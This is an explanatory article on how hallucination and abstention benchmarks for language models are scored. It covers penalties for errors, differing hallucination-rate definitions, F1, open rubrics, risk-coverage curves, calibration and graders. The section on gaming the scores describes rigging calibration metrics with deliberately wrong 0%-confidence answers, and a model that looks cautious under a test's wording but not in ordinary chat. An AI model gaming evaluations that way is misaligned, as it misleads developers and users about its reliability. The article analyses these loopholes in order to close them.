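Dividing the number of a model's correct answers by the number of its wrong ones gives the penalty at which it would score no better than a model that always abstains. The table shows this penalty for four models, again calculated from rounded figures. The September figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from the original version of *AA-Omniscience*.

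| Model and date | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Break-even penalty | Equivalent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2.8 | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 6.6 | 87% |

Allowing for rounding, Fable 5.2's break-even penalty is between about 6 and 7. For someone looking up a name for a quiz, an error does far less harm than that, so the model is clearly worth using. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, relying on all of the model's answers to questions this hard would be worse than having no answers.

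Fable 5.2's lead over other models also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a lower net score but a hallucination rate of 4%. Whatever its accuracy, that rate means it must have answered fewer than 5% of the questions wrongly, so it would overtake Fable 5.2 at a high enough penalty.

### Silence and the net score

A model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 on the original index and ranked fourth out of 36 models at launch. *AA-Omniscience* presents this as a limitation of the index, though no model abstained on every question. The lowest attempt rate was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

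The paper suggests that a future version could cut the penalty to half a point. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a silent model would still score 0. This would move the silent model down the ranking; with the November figures, GPT-5 would rise to about 14 and Claude 4.1 Opus to about 20. But it would also lower the confidence threshold for answering to 33%, so a model should answer even when it is nearly twice as likely to be wrong as right. Evidence about how much harm errors do would be a better reason to change the penalty. If a silent model ranks fourth under a penalty that suits the users, the ranking should show that the 33 models below it score worse than a model that never answers.

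Constant abstention also outscored models in other tests. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training, on 1,000 short factual questions with a penalty of 3. All 12 scored below 0, the score for constant abstention, with results from −0.23 to −1.08 points per question. Four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested also scored below constant abstention, at thresholds of both 75% and 90%.

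You can't tell from a negative score what went wrong. In Moon's study, the versions of the model Tülu 3 abstained on only 5–6% of the questions and the versions of OLMo 3 on 48–70%, but all of them scored below 0. When told to answer every question, the 12 versions got 35–61% right, so they lacked much of the knowledge they needed and also misjudged when to answer.

Training can also produce a model that always abstains. Arora and colleagues trained a small model with a standard reinforcement learning method, which adjusts a model toward responses that earn more reward, and gave it 0.4 points for abstaining. The model learned to abstain on every training problem. With their own method and the same reward, it solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%. A benchmark that ranks a model near the top for always abstaining would do little to discourage training that produces one.

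Very different models can also get the same net score. A model scores 0 if it always abstains, or if it answers every question and gets half of them wrong. A model could score 67 with 67% correct and no errors, or with 83.5% correct and 16.5% wrong. The first would beat constant abstention at any penalty, but the second only up to a penalty of about 5.

### The hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the chance that a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give a fully correct one. A model that always abstains has a rate of 0%, the best possible. In September 2026, the lowest rate on *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small can correctly answer few of the benchmark's hard professional questions, so it must have abstained on almost every question. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest index score at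 the time, 44.

Capable models can also have low rates. By December, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the two lowest, both at 4%, but a model with 1.7 billion parameters had the next lowest, at 8%. A low rate can mean either that a model abstains mostly on questions it would get wrong or that it hardly ever answers.

A less obvious problem is that the denominator consists of different questions for each model. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong, and abstains on the other 300. Its hallucination rate is 300/600, or 50%. Its developer then trains it to answer correctly 200 of the questions it had abstained on. The model makes no new errors, but its rate rises to 300/400, or 75%, because those 200 questions are no longer in the denominator.

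Real figures show the same effect. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of all questions wrongly and fails to get 21% fully right, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (12/21). Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower hallucination rate, 48%, but gave wrong answers more than twice as often. The two models took different versions of the test, but Fable took the newer, harder one, so the difference in questions doesn't explain its lower share of wrong answers.

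Other researchers use the same name for different measures. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) divides wrong answers by answered questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests how much models know about people, places and other entities, divides wrong responses by all responses. The three definitions give very different numbers for the same models.

| Model | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of correct and wrong answers | Wrong, of everything not fully correct |
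|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12% | 13% | 57% |

The share of all questions answered wrongly is the easiest rate to compare between models because the denominator is the same for each. It still needs to be reported with accuracy, since a model that always abstains scores a perfect 0% on this measure too. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama was wrong on 30% of them and Gemma on 59%. Because their accuracy was the same, this difference comes entirely from how often they abstained.

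Dividing by the number of answered questions creates a different problem. A model that abstains more tends to answer easier questions, so its answers look more reliable even if the model has no additional knowledge. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* deals with this by adjusting the methods it compares until they answer roughly the same share of questions, then comparing their errors.

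### Recall, precision and F1

Tests that include unanswerable questions often use measures from search engines and medical screening. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, counts responses in five categories, which make these measures easy to define.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct option is available | N1 | N2 | N3 |
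| No correct option is available | – | N4 | N5 |

- Recall is N5/(N4 + N5), the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.
- Precision is N5/(N3 + N5), the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions.
- F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

A model that always abstains has a recall of 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues still relied on recall in AbstentionBench because precision was usually high and ranking the models by F1 gave mostly the same order. That choice was reasonable for the models they tested, but it may not be once developers start to train for a high score.

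*MARO* (2026) shows how perfect recall can mislead. It compared systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, using 90 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones. One system refused all 10 unanswerable questions, for a recall of 100%, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the answerable ones in each run, so only about 35% of its refusals were justified. Two other systems scored about 0.10 higher on the answerable questions but slightly lower over all 100, because the first system got full credit for its 10 correct refusals. With so few questions, none of the overall differences between these systems was statistically clear.

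F1 takes precision into account, but it can still give a high score to a model that abstains on every question. If a fraction u of the questions is unanswerable, such a model has a recall of 1 and a precision of u, so its F1 is 2u/(1 + u). This score depends only on u, which varies widely between the datasets in the survey by Wen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Unanswerable | F1 for always abstaining |
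|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 1.3% | 0.03 |
| QuAC (conversations about Wikipedia pages) | 20% | 0.33 |
| AbstentionBench, as sampled by Arora and colleagues | 44.7% | 0.62 |
| MuSiQue (questions that need several steps) | 50% | 0.67 |

The AbstentionBench row uses a sample drawn by Arora and colleagues, in which 3,678 of 8,220 questions were unanswerable. On that sample, their comparison model, the ordinary Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had an average F1 of 0.59. Their own model scored between 0.47 and 0.68, depending on how cautious they told it to be. Those figures are averages over separate datasets, whereas the 0.62 for constant abstention treats the sample as one pool, so they aren't strictly comparable. Averaged over datasets, constant abstention would probably score somewhat lower than 0.62. Still, a reader who sees 0.59 without a baseline is unlikely to realize that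 a model could get a similar score by never answering.

A useful model can even get the same F1 as one that always abstains. If a model answers every answerable question and abstains on 44.7% of the unanswerable ones, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.447. Its F1 is therefore 0.62, the same as for constant abstention.

F1 also ignores whether answers are correct, since neither N1 nor N2 appears in its formula. A model could abstain on every unanswerable question, answer all the others wrongly and still have a perfect F1. For this reason, Pan and colleagues reported accuracy alongside F1, their main measure. Recall ignores correctness too. In Kirichenko and colleagues' results, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.1 8B both had a recall of 66%, but o1 answered 80% of the answerable questions correctly and Llama 70%.

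### Scores that give silence nothing

*Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, instead reports the harmonic mean of the share of answerable questions that a model answers correctly and the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstains. A model scores 0 if it always abstains, since it then gets no answerable question right, or if it never abstains. The mix of questions doesn't affect the score, because each share covers only one kind of question. If the imaginary model with an F1 of 0.62 got 90% of the answerable questions right, it would score about 0.60.

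*Dr. No* also uses a benchmark of matched pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one, so a model that always abstains again earns nothing. This scoring suits pairs that differ in a single missing fact, because a model has to notice when the fact is missing to succeed on both versions.

On answerable questions, however, both measures reward guessing, as accuracy does, because errors and abstentions both score zero. So does "abstention accuracy", a measure in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* that adds correct answers to justified abstentions and divides by the total number of questions. These scores can show whether a model distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, but not whether it abstains when it doesn't know the answer to an answerable one. Measuring that requires a penalty for errors on answerable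 questions.

### Numbers that belong together

The five counts contain enough information to calculate any of these measures, and a benchmark should publish them for each kind of question. With N questions in total, the average score at a penalty of L is:

(N1 − L × (N2 + N4))/N

A reader can then apply a penalty that suits their use. Partial answers need a separate count, because counting them as abstentions makes a vague model look cautious.

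A short summary should report at least three rates: the shares of answerable questions that the model got right and wrong, and the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The operator can add a combined score if it also states the penalty, the proportion of unanswerable questions and the score for always abstaining. Artificial Analysis nearly meets this standard for answerable questions. It publishes accuracy, the net score and the hallucination rate, and readers can calculate the share of wrong answers from any two of these. But the published figures don't separate partial answers from abstentions, and they can't show how often a model abstains on unanswerable questions because every question in the test has an answer.

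Even the five counts don't show how many of the abstentions in N3 were needless, because the model may not have known those answers. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) first finds the questions that a model can answer correctly under a reference condition, then measures how often it abstains on them under other instructions. This set of questions differs for each model, as it does with the hallucination rate, so the operator should also publish its size. A needless abstention rate of 10% means 5 withheld answers if the set has 50 questions and 500 if it has 5,000.

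## Scoring across different stakes

Kalai and colleagues use two examples to show that the harm from an error depends on the question. A chatbot that makes up the meaning of an acronym will usually do little harm, but one that overstates how many people an elevator can hold could get someone hurt. A penalty of 1, with its 50% threshold, may suit trivia, but few people would want a drug dose from a source that was 51% sure of it. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't quantify the differences.

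No single penalty suits both cases. A tester can instead state the penalty in the prompt and repeat the test at several values, or ask for the model's confidence in each answer and apply different thresholds afterwards.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues call a test open rubric if the model can see how errors and abstentions are scored, and closed rubric if it can't. *AA-Omniscience* has a closed rubric, since models aren't told the penalty. In their own experiment, Kalai and colleagues added a scoring rule to each SimpleQA question. Under one version, the model should abstain if its chance of being correct is below 75%, and an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for an error. Under the plain accuracy version, only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

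In February 2026, researchers gave all of SimpleQA's questions to four leading models to find out which kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method was a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice. If the two answers agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it says "I don't know". The researchers scored each model with and without the check at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

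The table shows the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, closed rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
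| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a closed rubric, the check lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who cared about an accuracy ranking would leave it out. With an open rubric, it raised accuracy by one or two points and also improved scores at penalties of 3 and 9.

When the penalty is zero, abstaining is pointless, so the model uses the check to pick the better of its two answers. The extra one or two points of accuracy therefore come from the second attempt, not from abstention. The check also improves net scores under a closed rubric, so penalizing errors is enough to make it worthwhile, whether or not the model knows the penalty. Stating the scoring rule lets a leaderboard keep accuracy as its main number without ranking a cautious model too low, since the model can guess when the rules call for it.

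OpenAI compared GPT-5-mini and o4-mini in 2025. In a rerun of that comparison, GPT-5-mini's accuracy under a closed rubric was 16.0%, below o4-mini's 20.6%. When the prompt asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed about the same, at 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It gained about 6 correct answers for every 62 extra questions it attempted, so roughly nine in ten of its original abstentions had prevented an error.

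These four models were told the scoring rule but, as mentioned earlier, still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the check. In all but one case they abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. A negative score is a more serious failure under an open rubric than under a closed one, because the model had the information it needed to avoid it. Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence, but a model could also score below zero by estimating its chances well and then ignoring the threshold.

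### How models respond to a stated penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models responded much less to the stated penalty. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, science questions from GPQA Diamond, and a sample of 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. The prompt included the points for each outcome, with penalties as high as 100. The models had to give a numerical confidence and work out the threshold themselves.

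At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Abstention nevertheless stayed almost flat as the penalty rose. The models' stated confidence and accuracy hardly changed either, so they hadn't become more careful and therefore more certain. Wang and colleagues then told the models to abstain if their confidence was too low, but this made almost no difference. Both prompts asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to give one.

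Moon showed how much small changes in wording can matter, using the 12 versions of small open models described earlier. With the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording and a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of 500 short factual questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% *lowered* abstention in both cases, by 5.5 percentage points without the added line and by 0.8 points with it.

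A tester who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% might conclude that the models had understood the stakes. They were apparently responding to the offer of a particular reply. Other wordings at the same 75% threshold gave very different results:

- 24% abstention when the prompt described the rule as points lost for errors
- 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of the rule
- 9% with a request for a brief answer
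- 55% with permission to abstain and no threshold at all

Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested models that abstained on only about 38–66% of questions with the extra line, and their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, unless the rule itself changes the model's confidence. Across five thresholds, models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Moon also gave the models an answer and its probability of being correct, so they didn't have to judge their own confidence. On a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold still barely changed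 how often it abstained.

The way a tester describes the incentive also affects the error rate. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. About 42% of its answers were wrong. Increasing the penalty from 1 to 100 points raised the break-even confidence to 99.4% but left the error rate at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points cut the error rate to 28.5%.

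Neither response maximizes the expected score. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, GPT-5 mini should never have answered, but it still answered about two thirds of the questions it could get right. The model seems to have responded to a large reward for abstaining as a general cue to be careful, and to have responded little to a large penalty.

These findings don't directly contradict those of Kalai and colleagues, whose larger models moved in the right direction. The prompt Kalai and colleagues used stated the threshold, so the models didn't need to do the calculation that Wang and colleagues required. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more when Moon supplied the probability. More capable models may well follow the rule better, but none of these experiments included the models that lead the rankings in December 2026.

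An open-rubric score therefore depends on what a model knows, how well it judges its own answers, and whether it applies the stated rule. To separate these, a benchmark can ask the same questions at several thresholds, keep the format otherwise identical, and report how much abstention changes. Moon recommends publishing this change alongside the abstention rate and which questions the model answered.

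### When users don't state the stakes

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A dog owner asking for a prednisone dose, for example, won't specify that a wrong answer loses nine points. Kalai and colleagues concede that this makes closed rubrics, which don't tell the model the penalties, more realistic. They also suggest that a closed test with different penalties for different questions could measure whether a model recognizes a serious error without being told, although someone would have to decide how serious each error was.

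In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested the default behavior of three commercial retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a customer's documents before answering. Each system had the same 1,000 documents and answered 1,000 factual questions three times. The researchers didn't tell the systems the scoring rule. They deducted 4 points for each error, equivalent to an 80% confidence threshold, and recalculated the scores with penalties of 1, 2 and 9.

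For 18 of the questions, the documents turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions and counted any answer to them as an error, even if it was correct, because the system must have drawn on something other than the documents. Google's system answered in 53 of 54 attempts, and 33 of those answers were correct. OpenAI's system answered 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's answered 9 times, and each was correct 6 times.

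That rule makes sense for a company that wants answers only from its own files, but it doesn't measure the harm of a false answer. Counting a true answer as correct restores 1 + L points, so the rule's effect on the ranking is easy to calculate. The table shows the published scores and then the scores with true answers counted as correct.

| System | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
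| OpenAI, published | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Google Gemini, published | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai, published | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.767 | 0.645 |
| OpenAI, recalculated | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.872 | 0.777 |
| Google Gemini, recalculated | 0.938 | 0.908 | 0.848 | 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai, recalculated | 0.844 | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.665 |

In the published scores, OpenAI's system leads at every penalty, and CustomGPT.ai overtakes Google at a penalty of 9. In the recalculated scores, Google leads at a penalty of 1 and is practically level with OpenAI at 2, while CustomGPT.ai is last at every penalty. OpenAI keeps its advantage at high penalties regardless of the 18 questions, but CustomGPT.ai's second place depends on them.

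The three researchers disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai, and they released their logs so that others can check the scores. They instructed OpenAI's and Google's systems to decline if the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such an instruction with each question. It still abstained the most, on 11.1% of questions, compared with 3.3% for OpenAI's system and 0.2% for Google's. According to do Rosario and colleagues, the difference in instructions means the comparison, if anything, understates their own product's caution.

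Hidden scoring shows how a product behaves when the user gives no guidance, which is how most people use it. It doesn't show whether the product would become more cautious if asked. A hospital that can write its own instructions needs to know both, so there is reason to include both kinds of test in a benchmark.

### Risk–coverage curves

If a model gives a confidence with every answer, a tester can ask the questions once and then calculate the results for any confidence threshold below which it would abstain. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk–coverage curve shows how risk changes as the threshold falls and coverage rises.

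Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why a single point on the curve can mislead. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has a lower error rate, but the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. You have to compare the models at the same coverage to find out which is better at deciding when to abstain.

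Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. Each row shows the error rate if the model gives that answer and those above it, and abstains on the rest.

| Coverage | Confidence in the added answer | Added answer | Errors so far | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 96% | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 95% | Right | 0 | 0% |
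| 40% | 92% | Wrong | 1 | 25% |
| 50% | 89% | Right | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 88% | Right | 1 | 17% |
| 70% | 86% | Wrong | 2 | 29% |
| 80% | 84% | Wrong | 3 | 38% |
| 90% | 81% | Right | 3 | 33% |
| 100% | 80% | Wrong | 4 | 40% |

The area under the curve summarizes these error rates in one number, and lower is better. With ten questions, it is the average of the last column, or about 20%. If the model had been most confident in its six correct answers, the area would be 11%, the lowest possible with four errors. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the area would average 40%, its overall error rate.

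The area depends on both how many questions the model gets right and how well it orders its answers. Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer more accurately, without teaching them to abstain. The area fell in 28 of 36 comparisons, often even though the models had become worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. To measure that ability alone, a benchmark can take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. In the example, this happens in 19 of 24 pairs, or 79%, compared with about 50% for random ordering.

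The curve also suits users with different needs better than training a model to abstain does. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three small open models and three sets of factual questions. They used one training method, TruthRL, which rewards correct answers and penalizes errors, to train three versions of each model with different rewards for abstaining. In eight of nine cases, the versions' coverage differed by less than five percentage points, while a threshold applied outside the model could produce any coverage.

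TruthRL training didn't make the models much better at choosing which questions to skip. About 84% of the questions they skipped were ones the original model had got wrong. An external threshold did just as well when confidence was estimated by sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed in meaning. The TruthRL models had a lower error rate at the same coverage because they gave better answers.

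### Calibration is a different skill

The ten-question model ranks its answers fairly well, but its confidence values are far too high. They average 89%, while the model gets 60% of the questions right. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Halving all ten values would preserve their order, and therefore the risk–coverage curve, but would make the model underconfident.

Conversely, a model that gave every answer 60% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on these questions, but nobody could use those scores to choose which answers to trust.

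Calibration matters when a user treats the model's confidence percentages as actual probabilities of being correct. Ranking answers well by confidence is useful only if the user also knows where to set the cutoff. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, so the model in the example would give its first four answers and score 3 − 9 = −6. If it had stopped after three, it would have scored 3.

HLE is one of the few widely followed benchmarks that report calibration. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), HLE's organizers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, asked models for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Their measure groups answers with similar confidence and finds the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. It then squares the gaps, averages them across the answers and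 takes the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. Some of the results are below, all for models that are now old.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

GPT-4o answered almost every question incorrectly, and almost always with high confidence. GPT-5's calibration was better but still poor. These results look worse than they would on an ordinary test because the organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. This removed many of the cases where high confidence would have been justified.

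Wang and colleagues' results show that calibration error can depend heavily on the choice of questions. They used a similar measure that averages the gaps without squaring them. GPT-5-mini's calibration error was 9% on GPQA and 57% on HLE, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 6% and 51%. Gemini answered a far smaller share of the HLE questions correctly, but its average confidence fell only from 94% to 89%. It had learned roughly how confident to be on hard science questions, but its confidence apparently didn't reflect how much harder the HLE questions were.

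Because of this, applying a threshold to stated confidence can improve scores a great deal, but still not enough. Wang and colleagues took the models' HLE answers at penalties of 10 and above and withheld those whose stated confidence was below the threshold. All ten models scored higher than when they decided for themselves whether to answer. GPT-5-nano, for example, rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale that divides each score by 1 + L. But all ten scores were still negative, so abstaining on every question would have been better.

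A tester can correct a model's percentages by using questions with known answers to measure how often the model is right when it says, for example, that it is "95% sure". Moon tried this with another signal, the probability a model assigns to its answer being true when asked to check it. The small open models had failed to adjust how often they answered to the threshold themselves, but after the correction they would have answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%.

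The correction didn't always carry over to new questions. When Moon learned it from one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set with more obscure subjects, the models scored lower at the 75% threshold than they would have by always abstaining. Learning the correction from the obscure set and applying it to the other made the models too cautious. A benchmark should therefore publish results for the models' stated confidence, without correction, and a company that wants to correct those values should use questions like those its customers ask.

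### What testers need from closed models

Developers of closed models let outsiders send and receive text, but often reveal little else. An open rubric still works with these models because it only adds a sentence to the prompt. Its main drawback is that evaluators must repeat every question at each penalty. Running SimpleQA at four penalties takes 17,304 answers per model, and the closed-rubric version adds 4,326 more. Kalai and colleagues spent about $2,800 on their experiment with four models, including the consistency checks.

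Confidence can come from several sources, and closed models rule some of them out.

| Source of confidence | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| The model states a percentage | Text only |
| Several sampled answers agree | Text only, but several times as many answers |
| The model assigns high probability to the words of its answer | Probabilities for each word or part of a word |
| A small classifier reads the model's activations | Access to the model's internals |

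Zong and colleagues couldn't use word probabilities for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because the developers didn't make them available. A benchmark open to every developer would have to rely on stated percentages or repeated sampling, or else accept different methods for different models, in which case a difference in scores might come from the method.

Selecting answers by the model's stated percentage confidence was competitive with using a more elaborate prompt. Zong and colleagues' prompt combines points for each outcome, a request for confidence, and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of factual questions, many of them obscure, and got 35.5% of those wrong. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56% gave an error rate of 32.3%. The full prompt was clearly better for Llama 3 8B, an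 older and much smaller model, with an error rate of 51.5%, compared with 57.1% for ranking by confidence.

Asking a model for its confidence can change how often it abstains. When Zong and colleagues removed only that request from their prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%. Testers who want to measure default behavior should therefore use a separate run without the request.

A full risk–coverage curve needs an answer to every question. If a model abstains on 40% of a test, its curve stops at 60% coverage, with no way to tell whether the missing answers would have been right. Zong and colleagues addressed this by letting the model abstain and then asking it for a best guess and a confidence level. These forced guesses can understate the model's ability, though, if it does little reasoning after abstaining.

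### How developers could game the scores

Calibration error is the easiest of these measures to game. A developer whose model gets about 60% of questions right could train it to say "60%" every time, which would bring the error close to zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, has a perfect calibration error of zero, while one that gives only right answers with 0% confidence has the worst possible error, 100%.

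The Brier score, which Wang and colleagues also report, is harder to manipulate. It is the average of (c − o)², where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and for any given answer a model does best on average by stating its true chance of being correct. But a model can still get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence.

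A benchmark can close this loophole by using the confidence to score the model at every threshold. If a threshold t is below c, the tester counts the answer, which earns 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If t is above c, the tester treats the answer as an abstention, which earns t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²/2
- wrong answer: (1 − c²)/2

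If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected score is pc + (1 − c²)/2. This is highest when c = p, so the model still scores best by reporting its true confidence. The expected score is then (1 + p²)/2, which increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.5, the same as abstaining at every threshold. The calculation relies on a connection, mentioned by Moon, that scores rewarding honest probabilities are mixtures of scores at single thresholds, apart from a term that depends only on correctness.

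For the ten questions above, the results would be:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model in the example | 0.65 |
| Same answers, always "60%" | 0.68 |
| Same answers, 100% when right and 0% when wrong | 0.80 |
| Abstaining on everything | 0.50 |

The example model scores slightly worse than the one that always says "60%", because its better ordering doesn't quite make up for its overconfidence. Publishing only this score would hide the better ordering, so a benchmark should also show the risk–coverage curve.

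Another option is *distributional* scoring, which scores how a model spreads its belief across the possible answers, not just the answer it gives. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes such a score and adapts 12 existing benchmarks to it. All six models tested had negative scores on half of those benchmarks.

A scoring formula cannot make a model act on the confidence it reports. Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence had little influence on whether models answered, so a developer could improve the percentages without changing what ordinary users see. A model with a high score for its stated confidence would then be more useful to companies that apply their own threshold, but not to chatbot users who see no percentages.

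Open rubrics have a similar weakness, since developers could train a model to recognize the wording of the test. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow the rule at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, which the model hadn't seen in training, it answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words, the model answered more than 93%. Moon wasn't trying to game a test, but a model like that could look cautious on a benchmark and behave differently in a chat. Testers can guard against this by varying the wording and keeping some versions secret.

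Averaging over thresholds also involves a judgment about stakes. Half of the thresholds between 0% and 100% are below 50%, where a model should answer even if it is probably wrong. That range is irrelevant to a hospital, which might average only over thresholds from 90% to 99%. The hospital can calculate this itself if the benchmark publishes the confidence and grade for each answer.

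## How a grader decides that a model has abstained

Every score described so far depends on a grader, the program that checks whether the model abstained on each question and, if not, whether its answer was correct. Some responses are hard to label even for people.

The grading prompt for *AA-Omniscience* includes an example in which the model admits ignorance but also suggests two names, one of them correct. The question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet.

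### The same response under different rules

Under the *AA-Omniscience* rules, this response counts as not attempted because the model states that it doesn't know. AbstentionBench's grader would probably count it as an abstention too, since its prompt includes expressions of high uncertainty. A grader that matches only the exact words "I don't know" would treat the response as an answer and compare it with the reference. If the two don't match and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the model loses a point instead of getting the zero it would get from the other two graders.

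The table applies the three sets of rules to this response and some other awkward ones.

| Response | AbstentionBench | AA-Omniscience | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not aware, but it could be Goldman or Ginet" | Abstention | Abstention | Answer |
| A correct answer that lacks some detail | Abstention only if the model admits the gap | Usually partially correct | Answer |
| "How much does your dog weigh?" | Abstention | Abstention | Answer |
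| A TV show's audience score, with a warning that it may be out of date | Abstention | No explicit rule, probably an answer | Answer |

Small differences in wording can also change the grade. In the grading prompt that Zhang and colleagues used, one question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The answer "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a response that names Malia and adds that the model isn't sure about the other child is an abstention. A response that lists several possible pairs of names is incorrect, even if one pair is right.

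### What each design misses

AbstentionBench uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, as its grader. The prompt describes what abstaining looks like for each kind of question and asks for a one-word verdict, "Yes" or "No". The definition is broad, which suits conversation. If a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, a model can abstain by replying that leopards don't have wings. But when the answer to a question changes over time, even an approximate answer counts as abstaining if the model notes its knowledge cutoff.

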